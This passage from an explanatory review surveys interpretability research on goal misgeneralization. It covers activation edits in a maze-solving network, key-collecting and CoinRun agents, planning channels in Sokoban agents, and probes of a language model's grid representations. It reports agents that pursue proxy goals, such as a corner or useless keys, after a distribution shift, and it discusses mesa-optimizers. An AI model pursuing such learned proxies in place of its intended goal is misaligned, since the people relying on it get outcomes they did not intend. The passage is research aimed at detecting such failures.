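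Adding the vector did not make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese. One explanation the team considered is that the network already detects the cheese well, so adding more of the same signal has no effect.

Turner also tried the vector on the fourteen networks other than the 5-by-5 one, having predicted with 80% confidence that it would clearly work on at least seven. It worked on every network that ever went out of its way for cheese, although the result for the 2-by-2 network was ambiguous because that network rarely did so. The 1-by-1 network never did, so there was nothing to subtract.

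### Adding the corner

The top-right vector is designed to influence the mouse's other apparent goal. In many mazes, walls block the extreme top-right square, and the mouse heads for a dead end nearby. Grietzer noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when an open path led closer to the extreme corner. Turner therefore edited a maze to open such a path, recorded the activations for both versions with the mouse at the start, and subtracted those for the original maze from those for the edited one. If *T* stands for the activations with the open path and *O* for those from the original maze, the intervention at strength *α* is

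*A′ = A + α(T − O)*

Adding this vector to the activations in the original maze made the mouse more likely to go to the top right. In some mazes where it had previously stopped in a dead end, it went to the highest and rightmost square it could reach. The effect was usually weaker in smaller mazes.

In one maze, Turner found that the vector had a minor effect at half strength and a strong effect at full strength. Increasing it to five times full strength made little further difference, but at twenty times full strength, the mouse became much more likely to go down or left.

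The vector often worked in mazes other than the one it came from. But in one large maze, a vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle instead of the top-right corner. The vector may partly encode where that corner was in its original maze, and the corner's position differs between small and large mazes.

Mini and colleagues also added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time. The mouse then ignored the cheese and went to the corner, as if each edit had acted separately. This surprised them, because in a network with many non-linear steps, the combined effect of two changes need not equal the sum of their separate effects.

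Subtracting the top-right vector, however, barely changed how likely the mouse was to go to the top right. Turner could not explain this, or why adding the cheese vector failed.

| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | no clear effect | mouse often ignores the cheese |
| Top-right | mouse more drawn to the corner | no clear effect |

If the vectors controlled how much the mouse wants cheese or the top-right corner, both adding and subtracting them should have had an effect. Adding the cheese vector and subtracting the top-right vector may have failed for the same reason. The cheese vector captures the difference that cheese makes, and the team added it in mazes that already had cheese. The top-right vector captures the difference that an open path to the corner makes, and Turner subtracted it in mazes that had no such path. In both cases, the edit would leave the network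 with nothing new to respond to. One could test this by adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector in a maze where the path to the corner is open. The explanation would be much more plausible if the mouse then searched for the missing cheese or became less likely to go to the corner.

### A signal to go up

None of these edits explains why the mouse sometimes goes to the corner instead of the cheese. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* addresses this question in the same 5-by-5 network, but examines the last convolutional layer, close to where the network chooses an action.

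The search began with two mazes that differed by one wall. To reach the cheese, the mouse had to go up in one maze and right in the other. A part of the network with the same activations in both couldn't be distinguishing these directions, so the researcher looked for activations that differed and found channel 121. Its activations added up to more than 35 when the path to the cheese led up. When the researcher rotated the mazes so that the path led in other directions, the total was never above about 10.

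The same pattern appeared in random mazes, and it was very reliable when the cheese was in the 5-by-5 training region. To see what happened elsewhere, the researcher put the mouse at the decision square in 25-by-25 mazes and selected those where channel 121 had a total above 30. There were 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with it outside, and in all of them either the cheese or the corner lay upwards.

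| Upward path and the mouse's likeliest move | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese was up, mouse went up | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| Corner was up, mouse went up | 0.2% | 60.4% |
| Cheese was up, mouse went another way | 0% | 4.4% |
| Corner was up, mouse went another way | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The mouse went up in over 95% of mazes in both groups, so the channel's connection with the mouse's next move held after the distribution shift. The channel's connection with the cheese did not hold. In training, a high total almost always meant that the cheese was up, but outside the training region it more often meant that the corner was up.

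The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the comparison doesn't adjust for distance. The decision square tends to be closer to both the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region. But channel 73 shows almost the same pattern for moves to the right. In mazes with a high total in that channel, the mouse went right towards the cheese 98% of the time when the cheese was in the training region. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse went right towards it 33% of the time and right towards the corner 65% of the time.

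This is only a correlation, so the mouse's move might have another cause. To test whether channel 121 caused it, the researcher set the channel to zero throughout runs in 1,000 mazes, with the cheese always at the bottom right. An upward push should usually hurt the mouse in these mazes, so it should do better without one. The mazes were 15-by-15 because the unedited mouse almost never found cheese at the bottom right of 25-by-25 mazes.

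The unedited mouse found the cheese in 40% of the mazes, and the edited mouse in 52%. The edit turned failure into success in 15.7% of the mazes and success into failure in 3.5%. Setting this channel to zero was reasonable because its value is often close to zero. Channel 7 in the same layer normally ranges from about 20 to 55, so setting it to zero would put the network in a state that never normally occurs.

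The experiment is good evidence that channel 121 pushes the mouse upwards, but it doesn't show that the channel is specifically responsible for seeking the corner. Anything that made the mouse less inclined to go up should help it find cheese at the bottom right. A natural comparison would put the cheese at the top left, where the mouse needs to go up. If zeroing the channel made the mouse worse at finding cheese there, the channel would be a general signal for "up" that helps or harms depending on the maze. The channel also can't be the only cause of the mouse's failures, since the edited mouse still missed the cheese almost half the time.

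*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* hypothesizes that many components push for particular moves, and the last layers add up their contributions. If the push along the path to the cheese is stronger than the push along the path to the corner, the mouse goes to the cheese. This would explain how the same network can produce both kinds of run without a separate part that picks a goal. It doesn't explain why components like channel 121 came to respond to the corner. One guess is that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, and later training added cheese-seeking until the mouse succeeded in all its mazes, without completely removing the older habit. Recording the channel at intervals during training could test this guess.

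### Agents with more than one target

The maze contains only one object the mouse might pursue. Researchers later looked for similar channels in a network that plays Heist, a Procgen game where the agent collects blue, green and red keys, each of which opens a lock, and then reaches a gem. Their network had only five convolutional layers, which made it easier to study.

The agent had learned to collect the keys in a fixed order because the locks required it. In a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where it could go straight to the gem, it still collected the blue key first 93% of the time. It was as competent as before but followed an order that no longer served a purpose. Behaviour alone showed this, as it did with the mouse that ran to the corner.

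The researchers put each of the three keys and the gem in turn at the end of the same corridor and let the agent walk towards it. Largely the same channels in the network responded each time, rather than separate channels for each object. Their activations rose and fell together, but at a different overall level for each object. In two of the layers, the average correlation between these patterns was over 0.93.

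If the activation level indicates which object to pursue, shifting it might change the target. The researchers added the same number to every activation in a layer. Adding 4.8 made the agent collect the green key first, instead of the blue one, 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 made it collect the red key first 52% of the time. The agent could still navigate, although with the most extreme shifts it more often collected nothing. But the researchers couldn't predict which number would produce which target, and they aren't certain that the shift works through the mechanism the agent normally uses to choose.

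A less extreme edit gives stronger evidence. Activations were strongly negative in regions of the maze that the agent still had to visit, and rose towards zero after it collected the object there. When the researchers set a region's activations to zero, as if the agent had already collected the object there, the agent stayed away. In the cross-shaped maze, it always went to the one arm they had not edited, even though all the paths were open. Because these activations also reach zero in normal play, this result is less likely to be an artefact of forcing the network into an unnatural state. The agent still avoided the edited regions when the researchers moved the objects around, so the edit acted on places rather than particular objects.

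Someone looking in the Heist network for a "blue key channel" like the maze network's channel 55 would have found no channel in these layers that responded only to the blue key, and might have concluded that the network didn't represent it. The two networks differ in size as well as task, so we can't tell whether having several targets led to the shared channels.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* reports a case where editing activations failed. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained on Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. Probes predicted the agent's likely goals from its activations with high accuracy. But probes that used only the agent's raw observations did equally well, because what the agent could see and was carrying often made the best next step obvious. Using the probes' directions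 as steering vectors did not make the agent pursue other goals.

The researcher had more success changing the weights. They trained copies of the agent to pursue particular goals, such as hunting cows, then transferred between 500 and 50,000 of the changed weights back to the original. The original agent then did as well at the new task as the retrained copy. But these weights came from training on the new goal, so the result doesn't show that the original agent already had a goal setting that could be changed. The researcher thinks the agent has a collection of reflexes tied to particular goals, and no general ability to plan towards whatever goal it is given.

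Changing one number in the maze network's activations could redirect the mouse. Activation edits don't automatically redirect an agent, so this result is evidence about how that network works.

### What behaviour had already shown

Langosco and colleagues diagnosed goal misgeneralization without any of these edits. They were somewhat surprised that mice kept running to the corner even when it had been an imperfect guide to the cheese in training. For example, the 5-by-5 mouse trained in mazes where the cheese could be on any open square of the region, so a mouse that ran to the corner and stayed there would often have gone without a reward. Its attraction to the corner is therefore a tendency that persisted even though seeking cheese would have earned more reward in training.

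The regression on three distances also required only pictures of the mazes and records of the runs. It showed that the mouse's choice depends systematically on the layout.

The edits mainly add causal evidence. Resampling and the +5.5 edit show that activations that normally track the cheese partly control where the mouse goes, even when the image doesn't change. Records of the mouse's runs could not have shown this. Moving the real cheese has a larger effect than these edits, which suggests that the known channels are only part of the mechanism. The edits don't settle whether those channels represent the mouse's goal or only the cheese's location.

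The evidence about the corner is weaker, although heading for the corner is the behavior that makes this a case of misgeneralization. Mini and colleagues identified channels only for the cheese. The top-right vector shows that changing the activations can strengthen the network's tendency to head for the corner, but Turner obtained the vector by opening a path in the maze and did not locate what normally produces that tendency. Channel 121 is more closely tied to the failure, since the same signal accompanies correct turns in training and wrong turns elsewhere. To explain the misgeneralization, researchers would have to trace that signal back through the network and find what in the picture triggers it.

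These results come from one trained network, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek showed that agents with the same training can differ considerably. Turner's tests of the cheese vector on the other networks partly address this concern, but they didn't cover the individual channels.

The edits have also not yet led to the better predictions that Mini and colleagues hoped for. Their 82.4% accuracy came entirely from distances measured on the maze. A fair test would be to predict the mouse's choice from the network's activations at the starting square, before the mouse has moved, and compare the accuracy with that of the three distances on mazes that neither method has used.

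## Whether an internal feature is a goal, a belief or a push towards an action

When the maze researchers first published their results online, a reader asked why they treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. Moving the cheese would most obviously change the mouse's information about where the cheese is, and channel 55 could hold that information without playing any part in the motivation. In that case, editing the channel would still redirect the mouse, but it wouldn't change the mouse's goal.

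The researchers replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant any part of the network's computation that draws the mouse towards a region of the maze, provided that the region follows the cheese when there is any. Under this definition, a signal that marks the region is part of the motivation, so editing the signal edits the motivation. They argued that every motivation must eventually break down into steps that don't look like motivation, and that anyone inspecting a single step will be tempted to say it only represents where the cheese is. They also pointed out that the channels marking the cheese seem to prompt pursuit under slightly different conditions. Channel 42, for example, affects the mouse only in certain parts of the maze.

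The reader agreed that any motivation must be made of simpler parts, but thought the distinction mattered for controlling an agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, there may be no set of false beliefs that reliably leads it to put the red balls in the blue basket, whereas changing what it wants could produce that behaviour in many situations. The researchers agreed about beliefs and said that this kind of control wasn't their main aim.

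The distinction also matters for diagnosing goal misgeneralization. If channel 55 only marks where the cheese is, finding that channel doesn't show whether the mouse's goal is to reach the cheese, the corner or both.

### Seeing the cheese and wanting it

Mini and colleagues conclude that subtracting the cheese vector probably removes the mouse's ability to see cheese at a particular place. The vector worked only for cheese near one spot, which supports this conclusion. The mouse also often behaved as if there were no cheese, but this is weaker evidence because a mouse that still saw the cheese and had stopped wanting it would do the same.

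Applying the same subtraction to the input image would erase the cheese from it, and nobody would call that a change of goal. Another reader proposed repeating the subtraction at each layer of the network. The edit should have much the same effect at every layer where the network is still identifying what is in the picture. The layer where the edit stops working would show roughly where the network begins to choose its moves.

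Another way to tell the two apart would be to compare channel 55's activations at decision squares in mazes where the mouse goes to the cheese and in mazes where it doesn't. If the channel records a belief, it should mark the cheese equally strongly in both. If it marks the mouse's destination, the mark should weaken or disappear when the mouse heads for the corner.

Mini and colleagues' plots come close to this test. They show the mark following the cheese around a maze, but don't relate the mark's strength to the mouse's choice. The edits provide more evidence, because when the researchers set an activation to +5.5, the mouse still sometimes went elsewhere even though the mark was certainly there. So the network can carry a strong mark that the mouse doesn't pursue, which fits a belief better than a destination. But an edited activation may lack something that real cheese supplies, so measuring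 the mark when the mouse ignores real cheese would be more convincing.

### Making the food unpleasant

Psychologists face a similar problem with animals. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or because training has made the sight of the lever trigger the movement. To tell these apart, psychologists make the food less desirable and see whether the rat still presses the lever, a test called *outcome devaluation*.

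Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson published a classic experiment of this kind in 1981. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one type of food pellet and received another type for free. The researchers then took the lever away and made each rat averse to one type of pellet by giving it an injection that made it ill after eating that type. Finally, they returned the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered food. Rats averse to the pellets they had earned pressed less than rats averse to the free ones.

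Both groups had been ill, so illness alone doesn't explain the difference. Pressing the lever produced nothing during the final test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that it led to something unpleasant. They must have combined their knowledge that the lever delivers a certain pellet with their new dislike of that pellet. After much longer training, rats can keep pressing even when the food has become unpleasant, and psychologists call this a habit.

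### Three readings and four tests

A feature here is any activation or pattern of activations that researchers can identify and edit. Suppose they have found one that seems connected with the mouse's pursuit of cheese. It could be a belief, a goal or a push towards an action, and each possibility predicts different results. If it is a belief, it represents where the cheese is, whatever the mouse does about it. If it is a goal, it represents reaching the cheese as an outcome, and the network uses it to select moves that lead there. If it is a push towards an action, it makes a particular move more likely, wherever that move leads.

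| Test | Belief about where the cheese is | Goal of reaching cheese | Push towards a move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the cheese | feature moves with it, even if the mouse ignores it | feature stays the same while the mouse still seeks cheese | feature changes only if the next move does |
| Edit the feature | mouse acts as if the cheese were elsewhere | mouse seeks something else, or ignores cheese everywhere | mouse makes one move more or less often, even where it does harm |
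| Make the cheese harmful | feature stays, mouse avoids the cheese | feature weakens, mouse stops seeking cheese | feature stays, mouse keeps going to the cheese |
| Transplant the feature into a new maze | mouse goes where the old maze had cheese | mouse goes to the cheese in the new maze | mouse makes the move that suited the old maze |

A goal can also be a marked destination, such as "get to this square". Like a belief about the cheese, this mark would move with the cheese, could be edited to send the mouse elsewhere, and would carry the old destination into a new maze. We can tell the two apart only when the mouse ignores the cheese or the cheese becomes harmful, because only a belief would still mark the cheese in those cases.

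The value test is hard to run on the maze mouse. A rat can learn between training and testing that a food makes it ill, but the mouse can't learn such a thing because its weights are fixed and it has no memory. The closest case is the agent that kept collecting keys after it had enough for every chest, when extra keys were worthless. Langosco and colleagues note that collecting them even lowers the agent's return, because it delays rewards and later rewards count for less. But keys were always scarce in training, so the agent could not have learned that a key can lose its value. The result could reflect either a goal of collecting keys or a habit.

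Researchers could instead train a new mouse in mazes where reaching the cheese earns 10 points on a white floor and loses 10 on a grey one, then change the floor's colour without moving the cheese. A feature that represents a belief about where the cheese is would mark it on both floors, while a feature that represents a destination would mark it only on white. To rule out a separate reflex for each floor, the researchers should also test combinations of floor, layout and cheese position left out of training.

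### Channel 55 and channel 121

Channel 55 behaves like a belief in three of the tests. Its high activations move with the cheese. Editing it can send the mouse to a new place. When the researchers transplanted activations for all eleven cheese-tracking channels from another maze, the mouse often went to the cheese's location in that other maze, as long as that location was near the top right. A general goal of reaching cheese would instead have sent the mouse to the cheese in its own maze.

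The evidence against a marked destination is weaker. It consists mainly of edits that the mouse ignored, possibly because its attraction to the corner was stronger, and nobody has run the value test.

The mouse's network may have no activation that represents wanting cheese. Cheese was worth the same in every training maze, so the network did not have to track its value. Fixed weights could turn an activation that marks where the cheese is into moves towards it. The preference would then be in those weights, and the activations would only supply its target. This is compatible with the researchers' reply, since the marker would still be part of the mechanism that makes the mouse seek cheese. It would also explain why editing the marker can change where the mouse looks for cheese without making it want something else.

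Channel 121, in the last convolutional layer, is better read as a push towards an action. Its high activations accompany upward moves, whether the cheese or the corner lies that way, and removing them helps the mouse reach cheese at the bottom right. If the channel represented the goal of reaching cheese, it shouldn't be so active when the mouse goes up towards the corner and away from the cheese. Researchers could test this further by copying the channel's activations from a maze where the mouse should go up into one where it should go right, and checking whether the mouse goes up anyway.

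### Blinding an agent to saws

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues edited a network that plays CoinRun, a game where an agent runs to a coin at the end of a level. They trained the network for about 2 billion time steps, until it failed about one level in 200. Like Langosco and colleagues' agent, the network had an actor that chose moves and a critic that estimated future reward.

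To find features, they calculated how much each activation in a middle layer contributed to the critic's estimate. They then grouped contributions that tended to occur together. Among the resulting features were one for coins, one for buzzsaws, which kill the agent, and one for enemies moving left. A feature of this kind is a direction *v* in the layer's activations, meaning a particular mixture of its channels. To remove it, the researchers changed the weights of the next layer so that it would respond as if each set of activations *a* were

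*a′ = a − (a·v / v·v) v*

This intervention subtracts however much of the feature is present and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers tested each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and counted the objects it collided with when it failed.

| Agent | Killed by a buzzsaw | By an enemy moving left | By an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
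| Left-moving-enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were highly specific. Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent about 34 times as likely to die on a saw and had no measurable effect on its other abilities. The other edit also caused a smaller rise in deaths from right-moving enemies, possibly because enemies can change direction. But the buzzsaw edit had only about 40% of the effect of making the saws invisible, so the network must have other ways to detect them. Repeating the procedure raised this to at most about 50% before it harmed the agent's other abilities.

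Hilton and colleagues describe the edited agents as blind. An agent that could see buzzsaws but no longer avoided them would die in the same way, so failure rates alone don't show whether an agent is blind or indifferent. Some of the critic's mistakes make blindness more plausible. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, the network misidentified it as a coin, and the critic's estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step. Another time, it misidentified the crouching agent itself as a saw, and the estimate fell from 94% to 85%. A feature that responds to things that merely look like coins or saws works like perception, which can also misidentify objects.

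These mistakes were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so they support this reading only for the critic. As with the cheese, a buzzsaw had the same value in every training level, so training never required the network to represent a saw separately from the need to avoid it.

### A critic that values the wall

Hilton and colleagues chose their features by their influence on the critic, which seems a natural place to look for what an agent values, but they warn that this influence can be hard to interpret. Every normal level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the critic's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The total is the same, but someone reading the contributions would draw opposite conclusions about walls in the two cases.

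Langosco and colleagues compared their CoinRun critic's average value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The comparison showed that the critic assigned value to the end of the level and not to the coin. The researchers also mapped which parts of each image most affected the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. These maps alone would have left it unclear whether the critic assigned value to the coin.

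The actor's runs through the permeable end wall had shown that it had learned a different stand-in for the coin, which was moving right. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value of every situation.

The critic's estimate ranks situations by how good they are, as a goal would, but it doesn't choose the moves. In Hilton and colleagues' network, the final layer has one output for the critic's estimate and nine for the possible actions, so editing only the critic's output wouldn't change any move. Removing the buzzsaw feature changed the agent's behaviour because the feature was in an earlier layer that both the actor and the critic use.

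### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

Beliefs, plans and pushes towards an action are easier to separate in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent must push boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so moving one to the wrong place can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that solves these puzzles well without a built-in planner. It runs its three layers three times before each move and carries activations over from one move to the next.

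For every square of the board, the researchers trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe's only input was the 32 activations at that square in a single layer. These probes did far better than probes given the raw board, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had computed the agent's future moves. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the predictions improved during the wait, as one would expect if the network was refining a plan.

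The researchers then edited the plan. They designed levels with a long route and a short one that the agent normally took. They added the probe's direction for "never" at squares along the short route and the direction for the required move at the start of the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the agent had to walk to the boxes and 200 in which it had to push a box to a target. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way 98.8% of the time and push the box the long way 80.6% of the time. Directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size, succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, although the first figure varied greatly from probe to probe.

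These edits changed how the agent solved the puzzle, but it still pushed every box onto a target. Changing an agent's plan can therefore leave its goal unchanged.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plan in a similar network without probes. They inspected all 96 channels and labelled 75 of them. Eight resemble beliefs, because they mainly show where the targets, boxes or agent are. Another 59, which they call path channels, show which way the agent or a box will move from each square, sometimes long in advance. The other eight show only the next action, so they are more like a push towards an action.

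They tested these labels by erasing what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles the agent solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of this gap is due to the larger number of path channels, but erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%. In a separate test on 10,000 moves, they edited channels to make the agent take a different action. This succeeded 88.1% of the time with the channels for box and agent movements, and about 99% of the time with the next-action channels.

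The channels that most reliably controlled the agent's next move were the furthest from representing an outcome, so a high success rate is poor evidence that a feature is a goal.

Taufeeque and colleagues also describe how the network plans. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. They compare the activations in the path channels to a learned value function, which scores possible actions, and conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a system that searches for actions to serve an objective of its own. They note that this value function differs from the training reward in a harmless way. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for every step, but the activations don't record a path's length.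 The agent still usually takes the shorter of two paths because the network finishes connecting it first.

This is strong evidence of search, but weaker evidence that the network represents its objective explicitly, which Hubinger and colleagues also require of a mesa-optimizer. The path channels show what the agent intends to do with each box. The preference for getting boxes onto targets seems to lie in fixed weights that start a path at every target. Making the network register a target elsewhere might get the agent to leave a box there, but it would give the agent a false belief about the board rather than a new goal.

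### What a feature needs to count as a goal

Researchers must be able to use the network's activations to decode the outcome a goal feature represents. A probe on those activations should also do better than one given only the raw observation, as the Sokoban probes did.

The network must also use the feature. Changing the feature should change the agent's actions in the direction its supposed content predicts, not just in some way. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier probes of the Sokoban agent gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan. Editing along those probes' directions succeeded in changing the agent's moves 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for editing the path channels.

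A goal feature should lead the agent to the same outcome from different starting points, by different routes, and above all after the distribution shift that separates the intended goal from other candidate goals. Channel 121 fails this test as a representation of the goal of reaching cheese, because its link with the cheese breaks down when the cheese is placed outside the training region. The Sokoban path channels generalize better, although they represent plans rather than goals. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their agent only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after they multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend its paths.

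Finally, to tell a goal feature from a belief, researchers must be able to change what the agent seeks without changing its information about its surroundings, and to change that information without changing what it seeks. None of the features in the maze, CoinRun or Sokoban networks has clearly passed this test. The closest candidate may be the overall activation level in the network that plays Heist, because shifting it made the agent collect a different key first in the same maze. But the researchers couldn't predict which target a given shift would produce.

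A mouse that reaches the corner by adding up pushes towards actions can show goal misgeneralization even if none of its features meets all four standards. Someone who insists that a goal must be an editable activation would have to say that this mouse has no goal, or look for its goal in the weights. The standards are most useful for judging claims to have found a goal inside a network, and are a poor test of whether the agent's behaviour has gone wrong.

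### Edits that create what they seem to find

An edit can make the network appear to use a feature that it doesn't use. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed how this can happen when researchers replace part of a network's activations with values from another input.

A toy network like theirs makes the problem clear. It takes a number *x* and computes three activations. The first is a copy of *x* that nothing later in the network uses. The second is always 0, although the output would respond to it if it ever changed. The third is another copy of *x*, which the output does use:

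*output = 2 × second + third*

For an input of 1, the activations are 1, 0 and 1, and the output is 1. For an input of 5, they are 5, 0 and 5, and the output is 5. Suppose a researcher suspects that the network stores *x* in an equal mixture of the first two activations. Their average is 0.5 for input 1 and 2.5 for input 5. To transplant the mixture's value from input 5 into input 1, the researcher raises both activations by 2. The three activations become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

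The network never uses that mixture to carry *x*, even though the edit seems to work perfectly. The edit switched on the second activation, which is 0 for every real input. Setting the first two activations to zero would have exposed the mistake, because the output would have stayed at 1.

Makelov and colleagues found similar effects in two language models, GPT-2 Small when it chose the name to complete a sentence, and the much larger GPT-2 XL when it recalled facts. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations could meet it. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their edits. Both sides accept that the method can work, and Makelov and colleagues include a case where they think it succeeds.

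Some of the edits to the game-playing networks are more exposed to this problem than others. Each of Hilton and colleagues' features lay almost entirely in a single channel, so removing one was nearly the same as disconnecting the whole channel, much like the check that reveals the mistake in the toy network. Channel 55 passes a similar check, but only slightly, because setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse slightly less drawn to cheese. Bush and colleagues' edits are more exposed because each used a mixture of 32 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues' results with individual channels make it much less likely that the plans themselves are an illusion.

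Researchers can also keep an edit close to what the network normally computes. When Taufeeque and colleagues erased a channel's stored values, they let the network recalculate its activations from the current board, so the channel lost its memory without staying at zero. Resampling uses values that the network produced, but it can combine them in ways that no maze would produce. When Mini and colleagues transplanted the eleven cheese-tracking channels, those channels could mark cheese in one place while the rest of the layer responded to cheese in another.

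## What probes and audits reveal about language models' goals

Unlike the mouse, which could get its goal only from training, a language model can also get one from its instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues told a model to reach a square in a grid, watched how it moved, and then looked for representations of the grid and the goal in its activations. They conclude that behavioural tests need to be combined with this kind of inspection.

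The researchers used GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. It received each grid as rows of text symbols, with A for its own position, G for the goal and # for a wall. They prompted it to get from A to G in as few steps as possible, and it chose one move at a time after some written reasoning. It could always see the whole grid. When the researchers hid parts of the grid in earlier trials, both this model and the much stronger GPT-5.1 backtracked needlessly and walked towards known dead ends.

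The model chose fewer optimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. It did about equally well when the researchers reflected, rotated or transposed a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. They take this to mean that it responded to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. But the comparison could miss a bias like the mouse's. If goals were spread evenly over the original grids, a pull towards the top right would help in some rotated grids and hurt in others, leaving the average unchanged. Sorting the results by the goal's position would be a better test for such a bias.

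A useless key affected the model's behavior. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. In grids with a key but no door, it still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

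Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. This would resemble the agent that collected more keys than it had chests to open. But their prompt for these grids also stressed that the model must pick up the key before it could open a door, so the model may have been following an instruction that no longer applied. Deleting that paragraph from the prompt would help distinguish the two explanations. The 75% figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because many wrong moves would bring the model closer to the key by chance.

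### A blurred map

To find out what the model represented, the researchers recorded its activations at the end of the prompt and again after it had reasoned. They trained a probe to predict, from these activations and a square's coordinates, whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. They then applied the probe to every square to produce a map.

A non-linear probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its accuracy was highest on 11-by-11 grids, at 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The non-linear probe's map nearly always marked the goal's square as the goal, but it often marked neighbouring squares too, and it identified walls poorly. The square most likely to be the goal, according to the map, was on average less than two steps from the real one, even in the largest grids.

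The map's accuracy fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards, while a separate decoder trained to predict the model's moves went from 41.5% to 66.5% accuracy on the next move. Before reasoning, the decoder got the next five moves exactly right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because routes often continue in a straight line and a decoder could learn which sequences are common. The researchers think reasoning shifts the activations from representing the grid towards supporting the choice of the next move.

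A probe of a model's activations should do better than a probe given only the raw observation, and the map doesn't meet that standard. The prompt contains the exact grid, so a simple program could read every square from it. The probe shows that the activations at a few points in the text contain a rough copy of what the model has been shown.

### Whether the map explains the mistakes

A model that takes a wrong turn may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing it with an inaccurate representation of the grid. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, and the researchers attribute those mistakes to inaccurate representations rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

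| Grid width | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

The true grid predicts the model's moves better than this map does at every size, with an average of 86.9%.

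The decoded map could still explain the exceptions, but the 57.9% also needs a baseline. A wrong move must go in one of the directions that aren't optimal on the true grid, and almost any inaccurate map would make some of those look right. The paper also reports that, of the moves that looked like mistakes on the decoded map, 86.6% were optimal on the true grid in the smallest grids and 61.1% in the largest. So in the largest grids, each map accounts for about the same share of the moves that the other can't explain. A useful control would add random errors to the true map until it was as inaccurate as the decoded one, then count how many of the mistakes were optimal on that map.

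Arghal and colleagues suspect that choosing a single location for the agent and the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed 3, 5 or 10 candidate locations for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But extra candidates make the test easier. If the goal is directly to the right, only a move to the right is optimal, but if it might also be one square higher or lower, moves up and down can count as well. A fair comparison would give the true grid the same leeway.

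The researchers also tried resampling, which replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere and the best move was different. Resampling one layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, even at the points in the text where the probes had read the map. Resampling all layers at once always changed it. But the model's later computation gets information about the grid only from the activations at the grid's symbols, so replacing all of those is close to giving the model the other grid. Replacing the activations in every layer just before the answer is close to copying the other run's answer. The study therefore doesn't show that the model uses the map the probes found, and Arghal and colleagues leave that question open.

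The probes mostly decoded what the previous section called beliefs, such as where the goal square is. The goal of reaching it came from the prompt. Researchers could look for that goal by keeping the grid the same and telling the model to avoid G or go to another symbol. Activations that changed with the instruction but not with G's position would be better candidates for a representation of the goal. To separate faulty beliefs from weak motivation, researchers could also ask the model for the coordinates of A and G, much as Everitt and colleagues tested a model's abilities one at a time.

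### Training in an objective to find

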